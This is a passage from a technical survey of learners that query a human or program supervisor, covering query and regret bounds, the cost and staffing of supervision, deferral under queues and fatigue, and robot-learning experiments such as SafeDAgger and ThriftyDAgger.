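Suppose the doctor has two actions, renewing or not renewing, and the learner estimates that the doctor would renew for 80% of similar patients. If the surviving models' estimates range from 65% to 95%, renewal is the more likely action under all of them, so the learner does not need to ask. If the learner's estimate is 60% and the models' estimates range from 45% to 75%, the more likely action depends on which model is correct, so the learner asks.

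The number of queries also depends on how long the class can keep surprising the learner, which the *eluder dimension* measures. It is the length of the longest sequence of states with the following property at some scale β. For each state in the sequence, some model differs from the true one by more than β there, although its squared differences from the true model in all the earlier states add up to at most β². (Formally, one takes the largest such length over all scales above a chosen minimum.)

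For a finite class, the eluder dimension is at most the number of models minus one. The class of 1,000 cut-offs reaches this limit, 999, even though its VC dimension is only 1, because an adversary can make the learner rule out the cut-offs one at a time. If the models are linear functions of d measurements, the eluder dimension is on the order of d.

### The two bounds

Let T_m be the number of steps in which the expert's margin is at most m. Let G be the total excess error of the learner's probability estimates, which is about ln N for N models and d log T for linear functions of d measurements. Let E_m be the eluder dimension with a minimum scale of m/4. Sekhari and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and leaving out constants and logarithms of T, both of these hold:

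- regret ≤ the minimum over m of [m × T_m + G/m + log(1/δ)/m]
- queries ≤ the minimum over m of [T_m + G × E_m/m² + log(1/δ)/m²].

These bounds are for squared error, where γ = 1. Other ways of turning scores into probabilities multiply some of the terms by constants. The learner doesn't have to choose m, because the bounds hold for every value of m at once.

The regret bound comes from splitting the steps by margin. In the T_m steps with a small margin, a wrong choice adds at most m to the regret. In the other steps, a wrong choice means that the estimate was off by more than m. The squared errors add up to about G, so these choices add at most about G/m in total. The second bound uses the same split. Outside the small-margin steps, the learner asks only when the remaining models differ by more than about m/3, and the eluder dimension limits how often that can happen.

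If the policy class is finite and the margin never falls below some fixed value, neither bound grows with the horizon. For a class of 1,000 cut-offs and a doctor who chooses the preferred action 90% of the time, the regret bound is about 9 and the query bound about 10,800, with the constants set to 1 and the δ terms left out. If the doctor chooses the preferred action only 55% of the time, the bounds rise to about 69 and 690,000.

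Most of those queries are needed only because an adversary might choose the states. When states arrive independently from a fixed distribution, Sekhari and colleagues replace the eluder dimension with a *disagreement coefficient*, which measures how much of the state space is still in doubt when the surviving models are close to the truth. By their definition, the coefficient is at most 2 for cut-offs on a line, where the eluder dimension was 999. The two query counts then fall to about 22 and 1,400.

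The bound for linear models avoids the curse of dimensionality. With ten measurements, a margin of at least 0.5 and a million decisions, it is about 5,500 queries, whereas the distance-based bound was vacuous. But the learner must assume that the doctor's probabilities are a linear function of the ten measurements. If they aren't, it can stop asking while still wrong, as in the case where the interacting drug is missing from the record.

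### Few close calls or many

A margin that never gets small is unlikely in practice. If a doctor's tendency to renew rises smoothly with the kidney score, the doctor must be evenly split on some patients. Sekhari and colleagues cover this case by assuming that states arrive independently and that the share with a margin of at most m is at most proportional to m^b. A larger b means fewer close calls. Ignoring factors that depend on the policy class, regret then grows as T^(1/(b+2)) and queries as T^(2/(b+2)). The table shows both for a million decisions.

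| Share of states with a margin of m or less | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Zero below some fixed margin | does not grow with T | does not grow with T |
| Proportional to m² (b = 2) | about 32 | 1,000 |
| Proportional to m (b = 1) | 100 | 10,000 |
| No limit (b = 0) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the last row, the learner may ask at every step. It mostly asks when the expert barely prefers one action to another, and the answers do little to reduce regret.

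A learner can have low regret in this model and still be risky. Regret is the extra chance of disagreeing with the expert's answer, so a wrong choice in a case where doctors split 55 to 45 counts as a loss of at most 0.1. The bound is the same whether the doctors are split because the choice hardly matters or because both options are dangerous and the evidence is poor.

The learner also acts before it sees the answer, but the proof shows that, with high probability, it asks whenever its own choice differs from the expert's preferred action. If it waited for the answer and followed it, its only remaining errors would be the expert's own. A doctor who departs from the preferred action 10% of the time could still give the wrong answer to one query in ten.

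Some dependence on the class is unavoidable. Sekhari and colleagues prove a lower bound in terms of the *star number*, which is roughly the number of states in which a model can differ from the truth while matching it almost everywhere else. In one example, with √T models and a constant margin, any learner that makes fewer than √T queries has regret of at least √T in some environment. For a million decisions, that means at least 1,000 queries or regret of at least 1,000. The obstacle is the same as in the proof with independent sections.

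### Labelling single states instead of whole demonstrations

In imitation learning, the environment usually restarts after an *episode* of H steps, and designers can either record complete demonstrations or ask about individual states. Judah and colleagues' method asks about individual states and reduces the problem to ordinary active learning, in which a learner picks which cases to label from a large pool. The number of labels it needs therefore depends on the active learner used. If the learner has to find a single cut-off and the answers are noiseless, seven well-chosen labels locate the cut-off to within 1% of the range, while randomly chosen cases would take on the order of 100.

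Sekhari and colleagues extend their query rule to episodes. Their bounds count small-margin states only along the path that the expert's preferred actions would have followed. Requiring the expert to be confident along that path is a much weaker condition than requiring confidence in every state. For example, a human driver knows what to do in the situations that good driving leads to, but perhaps not in the emergencies that a learner gets into.

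The guarantee is weaker by a factor of H because one wrong action can spoil the rest of an episode. For ten-step episodes with at most 1 point of reward per step, 1,000 models for each step and a margin of 0.8, the bounds with constants set to 1 allow about 1.1 million queries and a total loss of about 1,080 points, equal to the maximum reward from 108 episodes. That loss is small for a robot in a simulator that restarts after every episode, but it would be unacceptable if each episode were a patient's treatment.

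Whether asking about single states beats copying demonstrations depends on how easily the expert can repair a mistake. If one counts complete demonstrations, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* proved that interaction cannot improve on copying in general. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. In each round, their learner runs its current policy, picks one state at random from the run, and asks what the expert would have done there. Call the most reward that one wrong action can cost, if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the *recovery cost*. After N answers, with B candidate policies and probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's shortfall per episode is at most

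recovery cost × H × (ln B + 2 ln(1/δ)) / N.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, each episode lasts 100 steps and is worth at most 100 points, and the recovery cost is 1. To get within 1 point of the expert, the learner needs about 690 answers, leaving out the δ term. The corresponding bound for copying gives about 690 demonstrations, which contain 69,000 states. Answering a request usually takes more effort than recording one state, since someone has to stop and look at an unfamiliar situation. Asking still has the better guarantee for the same total effort if each answer takes much less than 100 times the effort of recording a state. In general, this effort ratio must be well below the maximum reward divided by the recovery cost.

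Irreversible errors remove this advantage. In Heaven or Hell, an expert who takes over after the first wrong action can't recover anything, so the recovery cost equals nearly all the reward available. The cost ratio would then have to be well below 1, but Li and Zhang assume that it is at least 1. In the example, the number of answers needed rises from 690 to about 69,000, the same as the number of recorded states. This compares two upper bounds, so it shows only that the guaranteed benefit of asking is gone, not that copying is better.

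The learner has to run its own imperfect policy to find out which states to ask about, but the guarantee covers only the policy it ends up with. If training happens in the real world, the learner may reach the fatal state long before it has its 690 answers. Li and Zhang also analyse a version that starts from recorded demonstrations and discards every policy that contradicts them, which would reduce early mistakes but not rule them out.

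### Noisy experts and long episodes

Noise in the expert's actions changes the comparison between copying and asking. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who takes the intended action with probability 1 − η and otherwise errs at random. The learner tries to match the intended actions. If η is 10% and an episode has 100 steps, only about one recorded demonstration in 38,000 is free of errors. After an error, the recording may show states that the intended policy would never have reached.

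Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can grow as (1 − η)^(−H), so each extra step multiplies it by the same factor. (Sekhari and colleagues had already constructed a case that requires on the order of 2^H.) A learner that asks about the states it reaches itself avoids this, because an error in an answer doesn't change which state comes next. For an expert whose intended action in each state is fixed, the number of rounds needed is of the order of

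log B / (shortfall × margin²),

where the shortfall is a share of the maximum reward. The margin is at least 1 − η(1 + ρ) if no single action receives more than a share ρ of the expert's errors. The horizon does not appear. With 1,000 candidates, a shortfall of 10% and ρ = 0.5, the bound comes to about 96 rounds, or 9,600 answers, with constants set to 1. For copying, the corresponding figure is about 3 million demonstrations.

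If the intended policy is itself random, asking overtakes copying only at a larger number of steps. The general upper bound for asking grows as H² log B / (shortfall² × (1 − η)²), and the learner must know how the noise behaves. At a shortfall of 10% and η = 10%, this is about 1.2 million × log B rounds for 100 steps, more than the 460,000 × log B demonstrations that copying needs when the noise is of a favourable kind. At 200 steps, copying needs several thousand times as many demonstrations as asking needs rounds.

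The learner in these results asks at every state it visits during training, so it saves queries by needing fewer training episodes, not by choosing when to ask. It also acts before it asks, which would be a problem in a deployment with irreversible errors. Noisy answers would be a further problem there, because following a wrong answer can itself be the fatal mistake. Asking three doctors and following the majority would cut a 10% error rate to 2.8%, and asking five would cut it to 0.9%, but only if they err independently. Asking the same doctor three times probably wouldn't help as much.

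The table lists the main bounds, omitting constants and most logarithms. "Average regret" is regret divided by T, and "shortfall" is how far the final policy falls below the expert.

| Result | What it counts | What the count scales with | Does the environment reset? | Does it allow for irreversible errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues | Answers seen after acting | ln N / (average regret)² | No | No |
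| Castro and colleagues | Answers seen after acting | √T / gap² | No | No |
| *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* | Answers seen before acting, at random steps | T × √(log N / regret) | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | Times the learner says "I don't know" | Number of hypotheses, or d for linear functions without noise | No | Yes, if answers are exact and the truth is in the class |
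| Sayedi and colleagues | Times the learner says "I don't know", with j mistakes allowed | (j + 1) × (number of hypotheses)^(1/(j+1)) | No | Only if the learner can survive j mistakes |
| Sekhari and colleagues, single decisions | Queries | T_m + G × E_m / m² | No | No |
| Sekhari and colleagues, episodes | Queries | H × (small-margin steps on the expert's path + the sum of G × E_m / m² over the H steps) | Yes, after H steps | No |
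| Li and Zhang | Answers about single states | Recovery cost × H × log B / shortfall | Yes, after H steps | No, the advantage over copying disappears |
| Sriraman and colleagues, fixed intended actions | Rounds of H answers each | log B / (shortfall × margin²) | Yes, after H steps | No |

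## Models that price a query or limit the supervisor's time

A query count becomes a labour cost once each query has a time attached to it. In the simplest model,

supervisor hours = queries × (handling time + recovery time) + standby time.

The formula includes the time a supervisor spends answering (handling), waiting to be asked (standby), and getting back into other work after an interruption (recovery). Supervisors who only answer queries need little recovery time, but a doctor who answers between patients may lose more time to the interruption than to the answer. If the doctor needs three minutes (a made-up figure) to recover from each two-minute answer, 60 queries take five hours instead of two. The formula leaves out the time learners lose while waiting and the mistakes supervisors make when they have too much to do.

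### From a bound to working hours

The distance-based bound of Plaut and colleagues grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in n dimensions. The table converts it into hours for a million decisions, assuming two minutes per query and no recovery or standby time.

| Case | Queries | Hours of answering | Working years of 1,800 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | about 31,600 | about 1,050 | 0.6 |
| n = 2 | 100,000 | about 3,300 | 1.9 |
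| n = 10 | about 534,000 | about 17,800 | 9.9 |
| Asking every time | 1,000,000 | about 33,300 | 18.5 |

This calculation uses an upper bound with all its constants set to one, so it does not predict how many queries a real learner would need. The learner might need far fewer, and for n = 10 the full bound does not guarantee any saving.

Queries also differ in urgency. In the one-dimensional prescription example, about 2,400 queries came from unfamiliar states, where the learner needs an answer before it acts. The rest were random checks, which a supervisor could answer at a quiet time. Only about 80 of the more than 1,100 hours of work would then be urgent. However, the proof assumes that every answer arrives immediately, so it doesn't cover a learner whose weights are out of date because some answers are delayed.

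A supervisor with 1,000 hours for a million decisions can answer queries about 30,000 of them, or 3%. In the construction with independent sections, a learner that queries at that rate has about a 35% chance of avoiding disaster, by the same approximate formula as before. Setting the supervisor's hours first therefore also limits how safe the learner can be, at least in the worst case.

### When an answer is worth its fee

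If each query has a fixed fee, the learner should ask when the expected loss that the answer avoids exceeds the fee. Suppose a doctor's time costs $120 an hour. A two-minute query then costs $4, which is as much as Doctronic charges in Utah for a whole renewal request. If a wrong renewal does $1,000 of harm on average, the learner should ask whenever the answer would lower the chance of a wrong renewal by more than 0.4 percentage points. (The wage and the harm are invented.)

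The loss from an irreversible error includes every later reward that the error rules out. In Heaven or Hell with a million steps, a wrong first action loses almost a million points, so a query with a one-point penalty is worthwhile if the chance of choosing wrongly exceeds about one in a million. An answer can also help with later cases, so a learner that considers only the present case will ask too little at first.

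Charging a fee for each query makes it possible to add the cost of queries to regret and minimize the total. In the earlier formula for one dimension, again with the constants set to one, the number of queries is the square root of T/ρ for an average regret of ρ. If a query costs 1% of the most reward that one decision can bring, the total over a million decisions is lowest at about 58,000 queries. At ten times that fee, it is lowest at about 27,000. The tenfold increase only roughly halves the number of queries because each query the learner gives up adds more regret than the last.

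Demand can react much more strongly when errors are recoverable and feedback is free. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, the learner makes its own prediction and may buy another from an expert. It sees the true outcome after every round, whether or not it asked. Before buying, it chooses a correction to apply to that expert's answer. A weather model that always forecasts two degrees too high, for example, is valuable if the learner can subtract two. The learner buys the expert's prediction when it estimates that its own error exceeds the expert's corrected error by more than the fee. It adds a bonus for experts it knows little about, since their early errors may come from a correction it has not finished learning.

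The paper proves that, with high probability, total cost including fees exceeds that of an ideal policy by at most order √T log(T + 1). The ideal policy knows the expected errors in advance. The proof assumes that the best correction and the expected errors follow simple known forms. In tests on weather data from Jena, where the experts were other prediction models, the share of rounds with a query fell from 96% to 0.1% as the fee rose fiftyfold.

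A learner can have low regret of this kind and still depend on an expert, because the best policy is to keep paying for answers if the expert remains better than the learner by more than the fee. At the standard fee, the learner bought an answer in every scored round on two of the paper's four data sets.

In a hospital, the available experts also change during the day. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), each case arrives with a list of the experts on duty, whose accuracy and fees may change. The learner scores each possible answer and each available expert, and usually picks the option with the highest score. Afterwards it finds out only whether that choice was right, so it sometimes picks at random to keep learning about the others.

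Its regret against the best fixed scoring rule grows as N^(3/2) × T^(2/3), where N is the number of possible answers plus the number of experts, and T is the number of cases. With two answers, three doctors and a million cases, that is about 110,000, or 11% of cases, leaving out factors for the size of the inputs and weights. Under an extra condition on the scores, T^(2/3) becomes √T and the figure falls to about 11,000. But the learner sometimes picks answers at random, as well as experts, so it would occasionally renew a prescription at random, which makes it unsuitable where one wrong renewal can kill.

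Fees also accumulate before deployment, while designers learn which expert is good at what. Standard training methods require an answer from every expert on every example. With 10,000 examples, five doctors and two minutes an answer, that takes almost 1,700 hours. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs at most one expert per example, which reduces the total to 333 hours or less.

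DeSalvo and colleagues' algorithm keeps a set of candidate rules for sending cases to experts. For each example, it picks one expert at random, and the more the remaining rules disagree about that expert, the more likely it is to ask. In the realizable case, the expected number of queries grows roughly as the square root of the number of examples. In experiments, the algorithm matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries.

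However, the guarantee on the quality of the final rule needs a lot of data. With five experts, 1,000 candidate rules and 95% confidence, the bound on excess loss is too loose to guarantee anything after 10,000 examples, and after a million it is still 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also assumes that designers already know the correct answer to each training example.

### Sharing a team of supervisors

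Models that charge a fixed fee per query imply that the learner can buy any amount of supervision at any time. With a real team of supervisors, the cost of a query depends on who else is asking for help at that moment.

Suppose 100 learners each make 60 decisions an hour and ask for help with about 1% of them. If each of the roughly 60 queries an hour takes two minutes to answer, two supervisors would have to work without a break. They could keep up only if each query arrived just as one of them became free. When queries arrive at random, two supervisors have no spare time to clear a backlog, so waits can grow without limit.

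In 1917, the Danish engineer Agner Erlang worked out how much spare capacity a telephone exchange needs. His formula, now known as Erlang C, gives the chance that a query has to wait. For a workload of a and a team of N supervisors, let S be the sum of a^k/k! for k from 0 to N − 1, and let W be (a^N/N!) × N/(N − a). The chance of waiting is W/(S + W). With a = 2 and three supervisors, S is 5 and W is 4, so the chance is 4/9, or 44%. With four supervisors, it is 4/23, or 17%.

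| Supervisors | Queries that wait | Average wait for those queries | Share of paid time spent answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44% | 2 minutes | 67% |
| 4 | 17% | 1 minute | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 40 seconds | 40% |

Three supervisors are enough if the learner can safely wait two minutes for help, as it can with a prescription, but not if it is driving a car in moving traffic.

The formula assumes that queries arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times vary randomly around two minutes, and that learners wait as long as necessary. Independence is the weakest assumption, because learners that run the same software on similar records will find the same things unfamiliar, often at the same time. If a new drug warning makes 30 of the 100 learners ask at once, that adds an hour of work. Four supervisors spend half their time on ordinary queries, so they need about half an hour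 to clear the extra ones, and three need an hour. During that time, nearly every query waits. A learner also asks most when its record is almost empty, so 100 learners that start on the same day need many more supervisors in the first week than the long-run average suggests.

Learners that share a record can avoid part of this problem. If 30 of them would send the same query, one answer may be enough, provided the other 29 wait for it. But if that answer is wrong, all 30 copy it.

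### Why fewer queries don't mean proportionally fewer staff

The theorems show that the query rate falls as the horizon grows, but a team's payroll falls more slowly because someone has to be available to answer the remaining queries. The next table again assumes 100 learners and two minutes per answer. It gives the smallest team for which at most 10% of queries wait, calculated with Erlang C.

| Query rate | Queries an hour | Supervisors needed | Share of paid time spent answering | Paid minutes per query |
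|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 27 | 74% | 2.7 |
| 1% | 60 | 5 | 40% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 6 | 2 | 10% | 20 |
| 0.01% | 0.6 | 1 | 2% | 100 |

From the first row to the last, the number of queries falls by a factor of 1,000, but the size of the team falls by a factor of only 27. In the last row, almost all of the labour cost is for standby time, so a better learner would hardly reduce it. If the service runs day and night, keeping one person available takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time employees. Together they would spend about 175 of those hours answering queries.

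Employers can reduce standby costs by combining teams. Ten separate groups of 100 learners, each with a query rate of 1%, need ten teams of five, or 50 people. A single team for all 1,000 learners faces 600 queries an hour, which 27 people can handle, as the first row shows. The combined team can be smaller because busy moments in one group usually coincide with quiet moments in another, so the saving shrinks when all the groups meet the same novelty at once. Employers can also give supervisors other work between queries, which replaces standby time with recovery time.

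### A fee that rises with the queue

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, point out that the classical theory of deferral assumes a fixed cost per case and immediate feedback. On a social media platform, posts wait for human reviewers, and the algorithm gets the labels it learns from only after review. Each post the algorithm sends for review therefore delays the others and slows the learning. Lykouris and Weng added this congestion to the model.

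*To Defer or Not to Defer?* works out the best rule for a language model that can pass questions to experts who have a queue. The model bases its confidence in each answer on how many of its repeated attempts at the question agree. The rule is still to ask when the expected loss exceeds the price, but the price is now the expert's fee plus the expected cost of all the extra waiting that one more question causes.

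In the paper's experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. One question arrives every round, and the experts finish a review in 35% of rounds. For the last question of a run, these figures imply that the system should ask when the language model has less than a 69% chance of being right, if no other questions are waiting. The threshold falls to 44% with three questions in the queue and 9% with seven. If the only penalty for asking were a fixed 0.25, the threshold would always be 75%, and the queue would fill with questions that were not worth the wait.

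The system must estimate the model's accuracy at each confidence level from completed reviews. If it used the average accuracy so far, a few lucky answers could make it stop requesting reviews, and it would then have no data to correct the estimate. The proposed algorithm therefore uses a cautious low estimate of accuracy, so it requests more reviews while evidence is scarce. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret is at most about √(KT) for K confidence levels, which matches the lower bound. If every level's accuracy differs by at least γ from every threshold it doesn't equal, regret grows only as K log T/γ.

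On a set of medical exam questions, the two language models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Even when all 20 attempts agreed, the models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A policy that treated the confidence scores as accurate had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best version of the algorithm. The experts in these tests were simulated and always right.

In this model, the queue holds at most eight questions. When it is full, the system has to give its own answer, even a doubtful one. That is reasonable if a wrong answer is four times as bad as a review, but it removes the protection that review provides when a wrong answer is fatal. A learner that could make irreversible errors therefore needs a safe way to wait.

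Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study agents that can wait and never guess. Each agent works on its own task and lacks one piece of information. It can search old records, ask the one person all the agents share, or work on other parts of the task. In each period, the person is available with some probability and answers at most one question. The model has separate costs for delay, searching, interrupting the person and answering.

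The cost of an interruption affects how long an agent should search before asking. In one example from Wang and colleagues, delay costs 1 per period, an answer costs 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should ask at once if an interruption costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after six if it costs 60. These costs are inputs to the model, not measurements.

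An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner, because searching would take time away from that work, whereas the person can answer while the agent carries on. In another example, one extra unit of independent work raises from 50% to 75% the chance that the person has to answer. A low query count therefore does not always mean that a system is well designed.

Wang and colleagues also prove that no rule that scores each task separately can always pick the right question to answer first. Suppose task A is urgent but its agent will probably find the information by searching, while task B is less urgent and its agent probably won't. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. But if there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably succeed alone and leave the person free for C.

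Finding the best policy for many tasks takes too much computation, so the proposed approximation calculates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. If two tasks both need the person and have no other work left, the extra cost is the smaller delay cost multiplied by the average wait for the person. With delay costs of 4 and 1 per period and a person who is available half the time, the extra cost is 2. When searching can no longer help, the policy based on this approximation has a total cost of at most twice the minimum. In 864 small simulated cases, its cost was within 0.07% of the minimum on average.

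It saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48, compared with a similar policy that ignores congestion. A fixed fee therefore becomes a worse approximation as more agents share one person. In a test with real language model agents and a scripted person, the saving averaged 11% when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, but there were only ten sets of tasks and the results varied widely.

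### Answers from tired supervisors

All the staffing figures so far rest on the assumption that a supervisor's hundredth answer of the day is as good as the first. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite an older study in which the share of cancers that radiologists caught fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row.

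In the staffing example, each member of a team of three answers 20 queries an hour and reaches 100 queries after five hours. In a team of four, reaching 100 takes six hours and forty minutes. A fourth supervisor may therefore improve the answers as well as shorten the wait, but answering a two-minute query differs from reading a mammogram, and nobody has measured the effect for queries.

The safety proofs by Plaut and colleagues also leave out fatigue, because they assume that the trusted policy's action depends only on the state. If the doctor's answer also depends on how many questions came before it, each unnecessary query makes later answers less reliable, and asking more can eventually make the system less safe.

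Zhang and colleagues' system uses the number of cases a person has already handled to decide whether to pass on the next one. In their model, the person's accuracy rises briefly as they warm up and then declines, and only the cases passed to them add to their fatigue. They train the system to be as accurate as possible while keeping the person's share of cases within set limits. On a standard image data set, they averaged accuracy over all possible splits of the work between person and machine. When the simulated person tired quickly, their method scored 72% and the best alternative 67%. When the person stayed accurate throughout, the scores were 80% and 79%. The model doesn't include recovery during a session, so it can't show how much a break would help.

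Mou and colleagues instead let the system track the expert's recent results, without assuming a particular pattern of fatigue. They tested it on image labelling, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. Overall accuracy was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than with a system that ignored time. Most of the gain came from learning when the expert usually tires, and hiding the expert's recent results from the system lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Recent results mattered more when the expert unexpectedly performed badly for a while.

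A system can track how well a supervisor is performing only by asking for help, so if it stops sending cases to a tired supervisor, it gets no evidence that the supervisor has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case just to check, which adds to the query count even when the learner doesn't need the answer.

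## Controlled experiments with simulated and human supervisors

Experiments can measure some of the figures that these models assume. In most experiments, a program acts as the trusted policy because it can answer thousands of queries without tiring. A few involve people, usually for minutes rather than hours.

The largest group of experiments comes from robotics and builds on DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. A robot running DAgger follows its own policy, an expert labels every state it visits with the right action, and the robot retrains on the labels. Later versions try to reduce the number of labels the expert must provide.

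### Predicting disagreement

In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car from camera images. The trusted policy was a rule-based driver with direct access to the car's position and its distance from other cars. Their method, SafeDAgger, adds a second network that predicts, without asking the rule-based driver, whether the learner's steering would differ noticeably from that driver's. If it predicts a noticeable difference, the rule-based driver takes over.

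Zhang and Cho tested the system on three new tracks. A learner trained only on recorded driving drove badly on its own. With the takeover rule, the same learner drove perfectly, and the rule-based driver was in control 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. That share fell as the learner retrained on the states in which it had given up control, and after three rounds the learner could drive perfectly on its own. Standard DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of labelled images.

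In an hour of traffic, 11% is about six and a half minutes. That could be one handover or a hundred of four seconds each. The difference matters a great deal to a human supervisor, and SafeDAgger has no mechanism to prevent many short handovers.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) used a different signal of the learner's uncertainty, the disagreement among several networks trained on the same task. On a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot, the method was safer than other versions of DAgger. However, it doesn't save queries. As *CubeDAgger* (2025) explains, the learner acts only if the networks roughly agree and their average action is close to the expert's, so the expert has to supply an action at every step. Later methods kept the disagreement signal and dropped the comparison with the expert.

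### Counting handovers

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, argue that each change of control has its own cost, because the supervisor must stop other work, take the controls and understand the situation. They estimate the supervisor's time as

L × (number of switches) + (number of actions),

where L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. A supervisor who takes over ten times for two actions each makes 20 switches and spends 20L + 20. One who takes over twice for ten actions each spends 4L + 20. Both supply 20 actions, so a query count would not show the difference.

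LazyDAgger asks for help by the same rule as SafeDAgger but keeps the supervisor in control for longer. The robot resumes control only when the difference between its proposed actions and the supervisor's is much smaller than the difference that triggers a request. While the supervisor is in control, the robot can measure this difference directly rather than predicting it. During training, LazyDAgger also adds small random disturbances to the supervisor's actions so that the robot sees a wider range of situations.

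In three simulated movement tasks with a program as supervisor, LazyDAgger needed 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger and performed at least as well. But it often needed more actions, so in the second and third tasks it saved time overall only if a switch took longer than 4.3 and 7.6 actions respectively.

A person supervised the physical test, in which a robot had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth. The robot attempted the task ten times under each condition. It succeeded zero times by itself, twice with SafeDAgger's rule and eight times with LazyDAgger's. SafeDAgger needed 53 switches and 34 human actions in total, and LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 actions. If a switch takes as long as five actions, SafeDAgger took up as much of the supervisor's time as 299 actions would, and LazyDAgger as much as 148. SafeDAgger tended to return control too early, and the robot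 ran out of moves in half of its SafeDAgger trials.

### Familiar states that are still difficult

A robot can fail even in a familiar state. In one simulated task, it has to pick up a ring and lower it over a peg, and the ring often catches on the side. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses both novelty and risk to decide when the robot should ask for help. Novelty is the disagreement among five networks, and risk is a learned estimate of the chance that the robot won't finish the task. The user sets a budget, such as 1%, and the program sets its thresholds so that about the most novel 1% and the riskiest 1% of past states would trigger a request.

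The table gives results for the ring task after 10,000 steps of training with a human supervisor. With HG-DAgger, the person watches all the time and decides when to step in. The share of steps is calculated from the reported totals.

| Method | Interventions in training | Steps under human control | Success alone after training | Success with help after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 15% | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
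| LazyDAgger | 82 | 10% | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 17% | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 42% | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger trained the best-performing robot, but its 1% budget limits only the number of handovers, not how much work the supervisor does. The supervisor stayed in control for about 49 steps per intervention and so performed 42% of all steps, each of which would count as a query in the theory. Compared with SafeDAgger, ThriftyDAgger saves the supervisor time during training only if taking control and giving it back takes longer than about ten actions. LazyDAgger required far less work from the supervisor and almost the same number of handovers, but its robot performed worse.

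In another experiment, a surgical robot had to thread a cable around four pegs, using only camera images. After training with ThriftyDAgger, it succeeded in 12 of 15 trials alone and in all 15 with help. It needed help six times, which took 23 human actions in total.

### One supervisor and three robots

Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once, all doing the ring task. Between requests, the participants played a memory game, matching pairs of cards. When a chime sounded, they left the game and helped the robots in the order the requests had arrived. With HG-DAgger there was no game, because participants had to watch all three robots. Each session lasted 350 steps, or about ten minutes (13 minutes with HG-DAgger). The last column is calculated from the averages, and for HG-DAgger it includes the time spent watching.

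| Method | Interventions | Seconds at the controls | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Supervisor's seconds per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 533 | 5.1 | no game | 155 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 448 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 149 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 415 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 81 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 365 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 40 |

Participants supervising three robots completed no more tasks when they watched constantly than when they used LazyDAgger. They also found it demanding to keep track of all three.

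Even with ThriftyDAgger, the supervisor of three robots was at the controls for 58% of the session. At that rate, five robots would take up almost all of one person's time. Each of the three robots already spent about 7% of its time waiting for help, compared with about 11% under SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger. The congestion models describe this kind of waiting.

The card game gives a rough measure of how much interruptions disrupt a supervisor's other work. Participants found about 7.6 pairs per free minute with ThriftyDAgger and about 6.4 with both SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, although SafeDAgger interrupted them more than twice as often as LazyDAgger. They therefore lost most pairs because they had less time to play, not because they played more slowly after an interruption. A card game is easy to resume, so recovery could take much longer for a doctor with a difficult case. Participants rated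 SafeDAgger as more frustrating than LazyDAgger or ThriftyDAgger, and complained that the robots kept asking for help in very similar states. The learner in the distance-based proofs can also make such repeated requests.

These experiments left other human limits largely unmeasured. In the single-robot ring task, the simulation paused until the supervisor pressed a key, so a slow response had no effect on the robot. Zhang and Cho trained one version of SafeDAgger to predict disagreement a second ahead and got similar results, but a program took over the wheel, and a person might need more than a second. Ten minutes is also too short to reveal a loss of vigilance like the one in the mammography studies. Participants controlled the robots themselves, so the experiment could not test whether people approve a machine's suggestions without checking them. That is a greater concern where a supervisor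 reviews recommendations, as in Utah.

### A benchmark for handing over control

In these robot experiments, the learner could practise with its supervisor before the final test. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tests learners without that practice. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, has 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The learner first masters easy versions of a task alone. It then faces unfamiliar versions with an expert program available, and must decide at every step whether it or the expert should act.

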